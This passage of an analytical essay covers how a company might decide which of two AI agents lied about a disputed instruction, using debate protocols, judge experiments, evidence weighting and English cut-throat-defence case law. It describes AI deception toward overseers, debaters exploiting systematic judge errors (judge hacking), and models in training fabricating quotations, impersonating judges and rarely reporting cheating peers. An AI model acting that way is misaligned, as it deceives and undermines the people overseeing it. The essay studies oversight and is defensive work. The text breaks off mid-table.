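An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims can't have a large effect on its conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose eight of twelve studies support a drug. Changing two of those eight at random changes each with probability 1/4 and always removes the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all be true, ρ is 10.

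Alice's guaranteed score is 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With three splits, the score is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. So even an honest Alice has little to gain from a long chain of reasoning. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, which the July 2026 version corrects.

If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety. But when two agents accuse each other, rejecting Builder's account would usually mean accepting Deployer's. The company could avoid this by running the debate twice, with each agent as the prover once, and making no decision if the judge rejects both accounts.

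### Judges with predictable mistakes

A judge's random errors are fairly easy to reduce. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) expects random errors to average out over the course of training, so it treats only systematic errors as a problem. It does not specify how rare systematic errors have to be. Random errors can't average out over time in a single dispute, so the company would need several judges or several debates.

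Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because a liar can exploit them. Suppose a judge gets 1% of questions about logs wrong, and all of these involve converting between time zones. If Deployer discovers this, it can steer the debate to whether 02:10 in one system's logs is 01:10 in another's, and Builder can no longer rely on the judge's average accuracy of 99%.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests a way to allow for such errors. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without specifying which ones. Bob may then replace the judge's answers to up to that fraction of questions with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds whatever he does.

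The hard part is deciding which questions to count. A judge who does well on ordinary questions may do badly on the strange ones that trained debaters steer towards. A reader of the post also objected that the questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob might be able to replace every answer Alice needs.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines such exploitation, known as judge hacking. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win and argue that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Jurors who share a bias would not help, because three copies of the judge with the time-zone problem will all make the same mistake. Voudouris and colleagues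 also consider it crucial that judges be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer them to, not just on average.

The opponent gives the judge some protection. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, found that models learned to fool an AI judge less when they trained against an opponent. This may not be the mechanism in the complexity results, where the opponent leads the judge to a step it can check. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge. A later rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, concluded that the opponent mostly seemed to discourage tricks that exploit the judge, and did not seem to lead it to a checkable step.

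### Resolving the disagreement together

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, presented at a conference in July 2026), the two models cooperate. In each round, both models identify the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They may end up agreeing on the truth or on a falsehood. If they still disagree, the judge has to choose.

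Jiang and colleagues prove that this method is at least as accurate as debate when the judge is weak enough and both models realistically estimate how likely they are to be right. A very weak judge can only guess between two expert arguments, so the result is better if the experts settle the matter themselves.

The proof assumes that the models are trying to find the truth, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model can defeat their method as well as debate. For a mutual accusation, the method may well be worse. Suppose the judge picks the honest side with probability r whenever the agents still disagree, and accepts whatever they agree on. A determined liar never adopts the honest account, but the honest agent gives in with probability a. The judge is then right with probability

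(1 − a) × r

which is never higher than the r it would achieve in a debate. If the honest agent gave in 41% of the time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Mao and colleagues' study, and r were 55%, the judge would be right only 32% of the time.

Looking for the crux is still useful if the company, instead of asking the agents to agree, asks each one which record would change its mind. If both name the messaging service's copy of the 02:10 message, the company knows which record to look for. If Deployer says no record could change its mind, the judge can ask why.

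### Debating what happened at 02:10

Irving and colleagues' results assume that a debater can work out the right answer. Builder could count primes with enough computing power, but it could not work out what reached Deployer's harness, however much computing power it had. If the message changed on the way, both agents would honestly make false accusations, and neither could correct the other.

The same gap prevents prover-estimator debate from helping. Builder's case might need three subclaims: it sent "test run only", the message arrived unchanged, and nobody sent a later instruction. The argument is reasonably stable, with a ρ of 3. But the guarantee for an honest prover requires Builder to know whether each subclaim is true, and it knows this only for the first.

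An honest agent that knows the truth still needs evidence to show the judge. Irving and colleagues note that two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. The handover case has the same problem if nobody reveals the message.

A short calculation shows how little debate can achieve without it. Suppose the surviving records would be the same whichever agent was lying, and the liar can say anything that an honest agent in its place would say. The judge then hears the same debate in both cases and rules for Builder with the same probability p. If Builder is honest, it loses with probability 1 − p. If Deployer is honest, it loses with probability p. At even odds, the loss rate, meaning the share of cases in which the judge decides against the honest side, is

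½ × (1 − p) + ½ × p = ½

A better judge or a longer debate wouldn't change this result. Lieutenant 1 in the story of the Byzantine generals was stuck for the same reason. The honest agent can do better only by pointing to something the liar can't imitate, such as a record that nobody had thought to check.

Often there is some evidence but no decisive piece. Debate handles these cases badly because it directs the judge to one step at a time. Deployer might claim that Builder dropped the word "test" by accident, that the messaging service failed to log the message, and that the backup missed that minute. If each of these happens independently 10% of the time, Builder can't refute any one of them, but the chance that all three happened is one in a thousand. Irving and colleagues describe the same weakness in debates about random processes, where a dishonest debater can choose steps that are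 each plausible but lead to an extremely improbable result.

The clues may also depend on each other. If Deployer always tries scripts on a test database first, that habit could explain why it both searched for the test-run command and opened a test database, so these may not be two separate signs that it had read "test run only". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* doubts that existing debate protocols will be enough for some hard-to-judge tasks, partly because there is no good method for combining related evidence. When clues are related, the company would do better to estimate likelihood ratios and allow for the overlap.

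In the original proposal, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes it, the judge automatically votes against a debater caught in a lie. This rule gives models in training a good reason not to lie, but it could do harm in a single dispute. Builder could lose for falsely claiming to have checked every table, even though its account of the message was true. The same paper notes that a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied.

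Debate is more promising when the agents disagree about something the company can check but would struggle to find. The table gives some examples.

| Disputed question | Final check | Does the theory apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,024 recorded commands corrupted the files? | Rerun one command | Yes, if the command gives the same result every time |
| Would the script have deleted the table in test mode? | Run it on a copy of the database | Yes |
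| Does a million-character message log contain an order to run the script? | Read the line that one side cites | Yes, if neither agent could alter the log |
| Did Builder never send such an order? | Look for one in a record of all its messages | Only if the record is complete |
| What did the message say, if no copy survives? | None | No |

If the only relevant record is one line, the company can read it without a debate. In a very long log, each agent has a reason to look for the lines that help its case, and the judge only has to read the lines they cite and enough of the surrounding text to understand them.

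The company could have two new copies of a model debate in place of the original agents, with each copy defending one agent's account. Both copies would get all the surviving records and both agents' saved contexts, so neither would be limited to what one agent saw. The original agents would serve only as witnesses. Before the debate, the company should put both accounts in writing so that neither can change. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with six revealed pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to commit to one false answer, and 74.4% when it did not.

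The copies should also be allowed to argue that the records don't settle what the message said. Irving and colleagues recommend that judges reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it can justify the admission. The opposing copy could rebut this argument by naming a record that does settle what the message said.

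## How often the honest side loses before a judge

The proofs about debate rely on assumptions that real debaters and judges only partly meet, so only experiments can show how often the honest side loses in practice. When exactly one side is right, the honest side's loss rate is 100% minus the judge's accuracy. In recent experiments, this loss rate ranges from about 10% to just over 50%.

### Loss rates in recent experiments

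In October 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* asked people which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. That month, Carro and colleagues tested people and AI models on statements about little-known science and technology. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had weaker AI models judge whether stronger ones had solved programming problems and grid puzzles.

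| Task | Judge | Debaters | Date | Wrong before the debate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective stories | People | AI models | October 2026 | – | 49% |
| Little-known science and technology | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | October 2026 | 59% | 42% |
| Little-known science and technology | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | October 2026 | 15% | 10% |
| Little-known science and technology | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | October 2026 | 15% | 21% |
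| Little-known science and technology | Gemma-3-4B | Claude Opus 4.5 | October 2026 | 28% | 53% |
| COVID-19 claims | People | GPT-4o | 2025 | 37% | 30% |
| Programming problems and grid puzzles | Weaker AI models | Stronger AI models | May 2026 | 17–37% | 8–22% |

GPT-5.2 has the lowest loss rate of the named judges mainly because it already knew most of the answers. A lower loss rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judge was better or the debate more useful. Such knowledge doesn't help in the handover case, so the rows with human judges are a better guide to it.

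The judges also differed by design in their prior beliefs and in the information they had. Carro and colleagues chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed, which is why people did worse than chance before the debate. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment could question the debaters, who had scientific sources to cite. The detective judges read a fixed transcript and never saw the story itself.

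In the last row, one model proposed an answer and a second model, the critic, was free to agree with it. The figures count every wrong verdict, including those where the critic agreed, so they aren't strictly loss rates. They also average over two very different kinds of error. The judges rarely rejected a correct answer, but they accepted a wrong one 22% to 47% of the time, often because the critic had missed the mistake too.

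Some of the samples are small. The human study of science and technology split its 507 participants across five set-ups. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the set-up with ordinary debates, and those percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. With a group that size, chance alone could move the 57.6% by ten points either way.

A verdict from a judge who is right 57.6% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (0.576 ÷ 0.424). If the company started at even odds, a verdict against Deployer would raise the odds that Deployer is lying to only 1.4 to 1. The COVID-19 judges were right 70.1% of the time, which gives a ratio of 2.3.

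Hearing both sides is still better than hearing one. In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, a single model argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged in both human studies, at 48.8% for science and technology and 60.0% for COVID-19. But a wrong adviser can do more harm than these averages show. Rahman and colleagues found that 51% of people who started with the right answer ended up wrong after hearing one model argue for the wrong one. In debates, only 12% to 20% of people who started out right changed to the wrong answer, depending on how confident they had been.

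Checking the adviser's claims doesn't necessarily help. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI model's answers and let them research the questions online. The participants became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. A company that listens to Deployer first and then looks for evidence may likewise become more confident in Deployer's account, even if it is false.

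Among AI judges, debate clearly helped GPT-5.2 and clearly hurt the small model Gemma-3-4B. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse, but that could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o hardly changed. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people, and 78.5% of the time when they played characters modelled on the human participants.

In many debate experiments up to 2024, the judge answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Elasky and colleagues' summary of these experiments says that debate helped in that situation, but much less when the judge could read the text too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding evidence, which would also help a company with a very long log.

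### The detective debates

The detective experiment comes closest to a mutual accusation. For each of four short mysteries with known culprits, the researchers paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers had suspected most. One model accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect. Over three turns, each model presented the facts that suited its side, made its accusation, and answered its opponent. Both had the whole story and were told to interpret the facts without inventing any.

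The researchers wrote one plain debate per story and 64 more in which one side used a rhetorical device. In half of these it was the side accusing the culprit. There were four devices:

- **Anchoring:** the speaker keeps returning to its own opening facts as the frame for everything else.
- **Verbosity:** it uses more words than it needs and adds an extra reason.
- **Jargon:** it uses legal or forensic terms to sound more expert.
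- **Fallacies:** it relies on a faulty form of argument, such as a false choice between two options.

Each of 369 people then judged one debate, with a bonus of $0.50 for naming the culprit.

In the plain debates, 75% of 32 judges were right when the culprit's accuser spoke first, but only 32% of 40 judges were right when it spoke second. Overall, 35 of the 72 judges were wrong, so the honest side lost 49% of the time, about as often as it would by chance. The stories contained evidence against the culprit, but the task was hard because the wrong suspect was also the most plausible one available.

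The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges picked that side in 174 of 297 debates. If the honest side had the device in half of the debates, as planned, it lost about 40% of the time when it used the device and about 57% of the time when its opponent did.

Each device alone had an estimated effect of 7 to 11 points, but the groups were too small to confirm any single effect. The overall figure may be too high for ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers first tested every debate on six AI judges and rewrote it until the device won over at least one of them and put none off.

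Judges had trouble noticing the devices. Only 30% could say which side was using one, and 49% of those who read a debate without any thought they saw some bias in it. Judges who correctly identified the side using a device were less likely to vote for that side (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit, which makes sense because an honest accuser can use jargon too.

Even the most confident detective judges were right less than half the time, and people who knew detective stories well did slightly worse than those who didn't. But in a pooled group of science and technology judges, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% among those who were at least 85% confident. The company would have to test its own judges before relying on their confidence.

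Judges' accuracy seemed to depend on which evidence they used. Of the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. In a story about a missing necklace, heel marks were a physical clue to the culprit, but many judges fixed on a colonel whose large pockets could have held the necklace. In that story, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the rest. In the easiest story, however, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

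The debaters were advocates who weren't accused of anything themselves, so a real dispute could turn out better or worse for the honest side. An honest Builder might remember something that leads to a new record, which an advocate working from a fixed story can't do. A lying Deployer could invent facts, and either agent might give in and apologise. The experiment more closely resembles a debate in which two new copies of a model argue for Builder and Deployer from the surviving records.

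### Stronger advocates and speaking order

Builder and Deployer should be well matched, but in other disputes one agent will be the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much an advocate's skill affects AI judges' decisions. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the real judges. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 AI judges decided between them. Some of these judges were the same model with different settings.

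Every advocate argued at random for either party, so one that won more than half its cases must have won by arguing better. If two advocates met n times and won m₁ and m₂ of those cases, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

|m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

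These cases have no agreed right answer, so the percentages aren't loss rates, but they indicate what a stronger liar could do. Suppose a judge would find for an honest Builder in 70% of debates between equal advocates, which is odds of 7 to 3. Deployer's advocate is stronger and would win 75% of evenly balanced cases, which is odds of 3 to 1. If the two effects multiply, Builder's odds fall to 7 to 9, and Builder loses 56% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

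Choosing the judge with the lowest persuadability would be a mistake. GPT-5-nano, set to reason as little as possible, had the lowest average persuadability score, but Suttle and Lillis found that it changed its decision in 58% of cases when they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Good advocates seem to have had little effect on it because it couldn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. The most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its decision in 11% of cases.

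The order test is useful because it works without knowing the right answers. If a question has a right answer and the judge gives different verdicts in the two orders, one verdict must be wrong. So a judge that changes its verdict in a share f of cases has a loss rate of at least f ÷ 2, averaged over both orders. At the rates above, that would be at least 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29% for GPT-5-nano. The company can run this test on its own judge with the actual debate, and discount a verdict that depends on which agent went first.

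A single correction for order won't work for every judge. Of the 20 AI judges, three favoured the first party, five favoured the second, and the rest showed no clear preference. The first speaker won 71% of the plain detective debates, but this may reflect the stories more than the order. The same side always spoke first in each story, so the result would look the same if the two stories where the honest side opened were also the easier ones. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write each round at the same time and showing the arguments in both orders.

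An AI judge can, unexpectedly, be more likely to change its decision when it sees that decision in the conversation. Suttle and Lillis had judges decide a case without any arguments, then gave them an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its decision 11% of the time when it saw only the new argument and 55% of the time when it also saw its earlier decision. This may be because the argument then looked like a user's objection. If Deployer appeals against a verdict, a fresh judge should hear the appeal.

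In a 2025 study of subjective questions, Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. But their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher in quality when the two were compared, so a judge who rewards the better-written case might favour an agent that doesn't believe what it is arguing. If the persuasive advantage carries over to questions of fact, a liar would be at some disadvantage, but an agent that is sincerely wrong would not. For example, a Deployer whose summary reads "run as instructed" could argue its case with full conviction.

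### Invented quotations and false charges

The detective debaters had instructions to stick to the facts, but a model trained to win debates may learn to ignore such instructions. In the experiment described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model solved mathematics problems and a critic earned more reward the more often a weaker AI judge rejected the solution. One version of the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic with instructions to attack. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length.

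The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The critic began to make up quotations and falsely claim that its opponent had misread the problem. It put its accusations in bold and capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid points were nearly always about copying mistakes.

When the accused model could reply, the judge went back to looking at the mathematics and stayed reliable for longer, even though the replies used bold text, capitals and accusations of their own. A reply made no difference with the normal judge.

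The model that solved the problems still reached a higher peak accuracy with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). Without a critic, it learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in its answers, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer.

Critics without such training make false charges too. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics objected to a correct answer in 0.8% to 10.7% of all cases. The critic with the highest rate objected to about one in six correct answers. False charges were more common with programs than with puzzles. A critic could pretend to run a program step by step and get a wrong result, and a judge that didn't run the program could not easily notice.

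True charges can fail for the same reason. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was 0. The judge replied with a table showing a special rule for 0, which the program didn't have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Debate didn't improve the accuracy of this judge, gpt-oss-20B, which tended to stop checking for itself once a critic had spoken. It had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one.

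The company can remove some of these errors before the judge reads anything. A simple program can search the log for every quotation and mark those that don't appear, and another can run any code the agents disagree about.

### Whether more judges help

A company that doesn't trust one judge could appoint several. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their errors independently, their majority is right with probability

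p² × (3 − 2p)

If p is 57.6%, as it was for the human judges of science and technology, a majority of three judges would be right 61% of the time, a majority of seven 66% and a majority of 101 about 94%. But p varies from dispute to dispute. The table applies the calculation to the four detective stories, using the accuracy of the judges who explained their verdicts.

| Story | One judge right | Majority of three right | Majority of seven right |
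|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | 72% | 81% | 90% |
| The diamond necklace | 66% | 73% | 82% |
| The leprechaun's trophy | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| The missing briefcase | 29% | 20% | 11% |

Most judges of the briefcase story blamed the innocent suspect, so a larger jury would have convicted that suspect more reliably.

A standard formula from statistics shows when extra judges stop helping. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always go wrong together. Then n judges carry about as much information as

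n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1 ÷ ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation ρ | Three judges are worth | Seven judges are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

AI judges can be close to the bottom row. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had small models check other models' answers against the correct ones. The best judges were right about 89% of the time, and majority voting added just 0.06 percentage points. Three equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached about 97%, so the models must have mostly failed on the same answers. Accuracy fell when they discussed their verdicts.

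Carro and colleagues tried panels of three and seven AI judges and found that the larger panels were not reliably better. This was partly because they gave the judges true or false beliefs beforehand, and half the panels had a misinformed majority. Their findings on discussion are more informative. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, group accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When they could discuss without having to agree, a judge who alone held the true belief gave up a correct answer 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the false belief accepted the correct answer 18% of the time.

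Panels that mixed models from several companies did better. On these panels, the lone judge with the false belief was the more likely to give way, and discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges also played different characters, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the improvement.

Human judges did best when they voted and each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, so the honest side still lost about 35% of the time. Most of the gain came from the debate rather than the vote. Individual judges in roughly the same pool were right about 61% of the time after the debate, and a simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time. Discussing the question for a few minutes before giving a final answer made no difference.

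Weighting by confidence can help only if confident judges are right more often. They were among the science and technology judges but not among the detective judges, for whom weighting might have made the results worse. The company should therefore test the judges on old disputes that the records have already settled before it relies on a panel. If they all fail on the same disputes, the company doesn't need to pay for the extra judges.

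## Reaching a verdict or leaving the case undecided

The company may now have several pieces of evidence about the 02:10 message, none of them decisive. It has to combine them into one probability, then decide whether to act against one agent, leave both running, or suspend both without a verdict.

### Combining the evidence

The company starts at even odds because Builder and Deployer run on the same model. Suppose Deployer contradicts the records slightly more often than Builder does in the interviews, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The agents then debate before a judge who is right 70% of the time, and the judge rules against Deployer. That verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33.

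Finally, the messaging service finds a delivery log. It doesn't contain the text of the message, but it gives the length as 13 characters when the message left Builder. "Test run only" has 13 characters and "run" has three. The service sometimes adds a header of ten characters, so the log doesn't rule out "run", but the company judges it 20 times as probable if Deployer is lying as if Builder is. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

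| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Odds that Deployer is lying | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Contradictions in the interviews | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| The judge's verdict | 2.33 | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |
| The delivery log | 20 | 70 to 1 | 98.6% |

The interviews and the debate required most of the work, but they leave a 22% chance that Builder is the liar, which the log reduces to 1.4%.

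Multiplying the ratios like this is right only if the pieces of evidence are independent. For two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, the exact rule is

combined ratio = (ratio of E₁) × (ratio of E₂ once E₁ is known)

The second factor equals the ordinary ratio of E₂ only if E₁ makes E₂ no more and no less probable, whichever agent is lying.

A judge who has read the delivery log breaks this condition. Suppose the judge based the verdict only on the log's figure of 13 characters. Anyone who knew about the log could then have predicted the verdict, whichever agent was lying, so the verdict has a ratio of 1. The correct odds are 1.5 × 20, or 30 to 1, which is a probability of 96.8%. If the company also multiplied in the verdict, it would count the log twice and put the chance of a mistake at less than half its real size. The simplest remedy is to have the judge rule before seeing any record that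 the company will count separately.

The judge's 70% may also be an average of two different accuracy rates. A judge who favours the first speaker might be right in 90% of disputes when Deployer is lying and 50% when Builder is. A verdict against Deployer then has a ratio of only 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8.

All these odds assume that exactly one agent is lying. Suppose the company had instead allowed a 10% chance that a fault cut off the words "test" and "only" on the way to Deployer, and a 45% chance for each agent that it was lying. The log shows what Builder sent, so it is equally consistent with a fault and with a lie by Deployer. Suppose also that the judge is equally likely to rule either way if neither agent is lying.

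| Explanation | Probability before | Contradictions | Verdict | Log | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer is lying | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 20 | 9.45 | 89.3% |
| Builder is lying | 0.45 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.135 | 1.3% |
| A fault changed the message | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 1.0 | 9.4% |

The probability that Deployer is lying falls from 98.6% to 89.3%. The evidence almost clears Builder but does little to show that Deployer lied. The company needs a record of what reached Deployer to show that.

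### When to act against one agent

How sure the company has to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let C_w be the loss from sanctioning an innocent agent, for example by replacing it or permanently removing its access, and let C_m be the loss from leaving a liar in place. Let p be the probability that Deployer is lying, and assume again that exactly one agent is lying.

If the company leaves both agents at work, a liar stays in place and the cost is C_m. If it acts against Deployer and is right, it avoids both costs. If it is wrong, it has sanctioned an innocent agent and also left Builder, the liar, in place. The expected cost of acting is therefore

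(1 − p) × (C_w + C_m)

This is less than C_m when

p > C_w ÷ (C_w + C_m)

If C_w is 9 and C_m is 1, the threshold is 90%. At 78% the company should leave Deployer alone, and at 98.6% it should act.

A third option is to suspend both agents. This removes the liar even if the company doesn't know which agent is lying, but the company also loses the honest agent's work. Suppose the loss from this option is 0.5.

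| Probability that Deployer is lying | Act against Deployer | Leave both at work | Suspend both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 2.2 | 1 | **0.5** |
| 93% | 0.7 | 1 | **0.5** |
| 98.6% | **0.14** | 1 | 0.5 |

The company should now never leave both agents at work, and it needs to be 95% sure before it acts against Deployer. With only the first two options, it would have sanctioned Deployer at 93%. If the suspension cost is C_s, the new threshold is 1 − C_s ÷ (C_w + C_m), provided that C_s is below C_m.

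Being able to suspend both agents matters most when a liar could do serious damage. If C_m rises from 1 to 9 and the company can't suspend both, the threshold falls to 50%, so it would act on even slight evidence against one agent. If it can suspend both for 0.5, the threshold rises to 97%.

However, the loss from a suspension grows with time. At 0.1 a day, it reaches 0.5 after five days and equals the loss from leaving a liar at work after ten. A longer suspension makes sense only while the company still expects to find a record. Once it no longer does, it could put both agents back to work with fewer permissions, for example without the right to delete tables.

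The company should set its threshold as a number before it sees the evidence, because words are easy to misread. English juries may convict only if they are "sure", and a survey by McKeown, Keane and Stares (2026) suggests a serious risk that jurors take this to mean "absolutely certain". They also suggest that juries may need to hear that the standard stays the same however serious the offence. The company's threshold, by contrast, should change with the harm a mistake would do.

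### Defendants who blame each other

English criminal courts often try defendants who blame each other, a tactic lawyers call a cut-throat defence. The usual guidance for juries comes from the Court of Appeal's *Jones & Anor, R v* (2003), better known as Jones and Jenkins. A man died after two 16-year-olds followed him out of a Welsh pub, and nobody else saw what they did to him. Jones said they had both hit him, but not hard enough to kill. Jenkins said Jones had done all of it. The trial judge gave no specific warning about the evidence each gave against the other, and the jury convicted both of murder.

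The Court of Appeal called the missing warning a serious omission and recommended that judges put four points to a jury:

1. Consider the case for and against each defendant separately.
2. Decide it on all the evidence, including what the other defendant said.
3. Remember that a defendant who gives evidence about the other may have an interest to serve.
4. Assess the defendants' evidence in the same way as any other witness's.

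According to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the court quashed both convictions and ordered a retrial. Jenkins succeeded because of new evidence from a custody officer, who said Jones had confessed and cleared Jenkins.

*Regina v Burrows* (1999) had taken the opposite view. In that drugs case, any warning would have applied to both defendants and told the jury to distrust each one's evidence just because it incriminated the other. The court thought this might lead to a complaint that the jury had not approached the case with an open mind. Official guidance then advised judges to give no warning when defendants had accused each other. In *Jones and Jenkins*, the Court of Appeal said that *Burrows* depended on its own facts and that a judge can word a warning neutrally.

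A warning that applies equally to both defendants can't help a jury choose between them, and neither can the accusations. The warning is still useful because the jury doesn't have to choose. The jury can decide that neither accusation proves anything and look at the rest of the evidence.

Guidance to judges now follows Jones and Jenkins. Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues (2024), in *The Crown Court Compendium*, advise that a warning will "almost always" be necessary when one defendant gives evidence against another. The judge should give it without unnecessarily weakening either defendant's evidence. If independent evidence might support an accusation, the judge should identify it and leave the jury to decide whether it does. If there is none, the judge may point that out, but the jury can still rely on the accusation if it is sure that the witness is telling the truth. (The latest update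 is the Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium* (2026).)

The Court of Appeal's *Khan v R* (2022) shows the warning in use. A man died of a single stab wound in a Birmingham hotel, and Khan and his friend Bello each said that the other had stabbed him. The prosecution argued that Bello had used the knife and Khan had encouraged him, and that the jury would have to acquit both if it was not sure about Bello. The judge disagreed and let the jury consider whether either man was the stabber. The jury acquitted Bello and convicted Khan of manslaughter.

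Khan's lawyers argued on appeal that the judge should have warned the jury specifically about Bello's evidence. The Court of Appeal considered that a warning about only one of the two would have been grossly unfair, and approved the neutral one. It also explained that the jury could acquit Bello if he "was or might be telling the truth". The case against Khan didn't rest on Bello's word alone. Khan had the dead man's blood on his clothes, and in recorded calls from custody he discussed with a witness what she would say.

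A court can acquit both defendants even if it is certain that one of them is guilty, because the jury must be sure of each defendant's guilt separately. If the evidence showed a 78% chance that one was guilty and a 22% chance that the other was, the jury should convict neither.

Both agents can also be guilty. In the Court of Appeal's *R v Erik Muci* (2026), UK Border Force officers had found more than two tonnes of cocaine in a shipment of bananas. One defendant, Zhutev, told the jury that Muci had duped him. After the prosecution's closing speech, Zhutev pleaded guilty, which meant his story had been false. The judge told the jurors to disregard his evidence, and they convicted Muci on the prosecution's evidence, much of it about phones. So if the company catches Deployer in a lie, it should set aside Deployer's accusation but not assume Builder's account is true.

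Jenkins had refused to answer police questions, so by the time of the trial he could fit his account to the evidence. This is one more reason to put both agents' accounts on record before revealing anything to either. In the Court of Appeal's *Slack and Johnson, R v* (2010), the trial judge repeatedly told the jury that what a defendant had said to police or friends was not evidence against the others, who had not been there to answer it. The company can consider such statements, but it should let the accused agent answer each accusation before giving it any weight.

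The company differs from a criminal court mainly in what it can do when nobody proves anything. A court that isn't sure has to acquit, because the defendant's liberty is at stake. The company can keep both agents away from the database without finding that either did anything wrong.

### What agents gain by accusing

The company's policy on disputes may influence what agents report in the future. An agent can respond to the policy if its instructions describe the policy or if the company trains the agent on the outcomes of past disputes. How strongly agents respond is uncertain, so the following reasoning shows only the direction of the effect.

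If the company punishes both agents whenever they accuse each other, a guilty agent can get its accuser punished by accusing it in return. Builder would then do better to stay silent when it sees Deployer run a script without authority. Many of the models that Ozer and colleagues tested rarely reported a cheating peer in the first place. A suspension can also discourage reporting if it counts against the agents later, so it should be short, and an unresolved dispute should not by itself lower either agent's standing.

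Rewarding accusers creates the opposite problem. Suppose an accuser gains R if the judge agrees with it and pays F if the judge does not. Write q for the loss rate, so that a truthful accuser loses with probability q and a false one wins with probability q. A true accusation is worth making if (1 − q) × R is greater than q × F. A false one isn't worth making if q × R is less than (1 − q) × F. The penalty has to satisfy both conditions:

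q ÷ (1 − q) < F ÷ R < (1 − q) ÷ q

| Loss rate | Penalty must be more than | Penalty must be less than |
|---|---|---|
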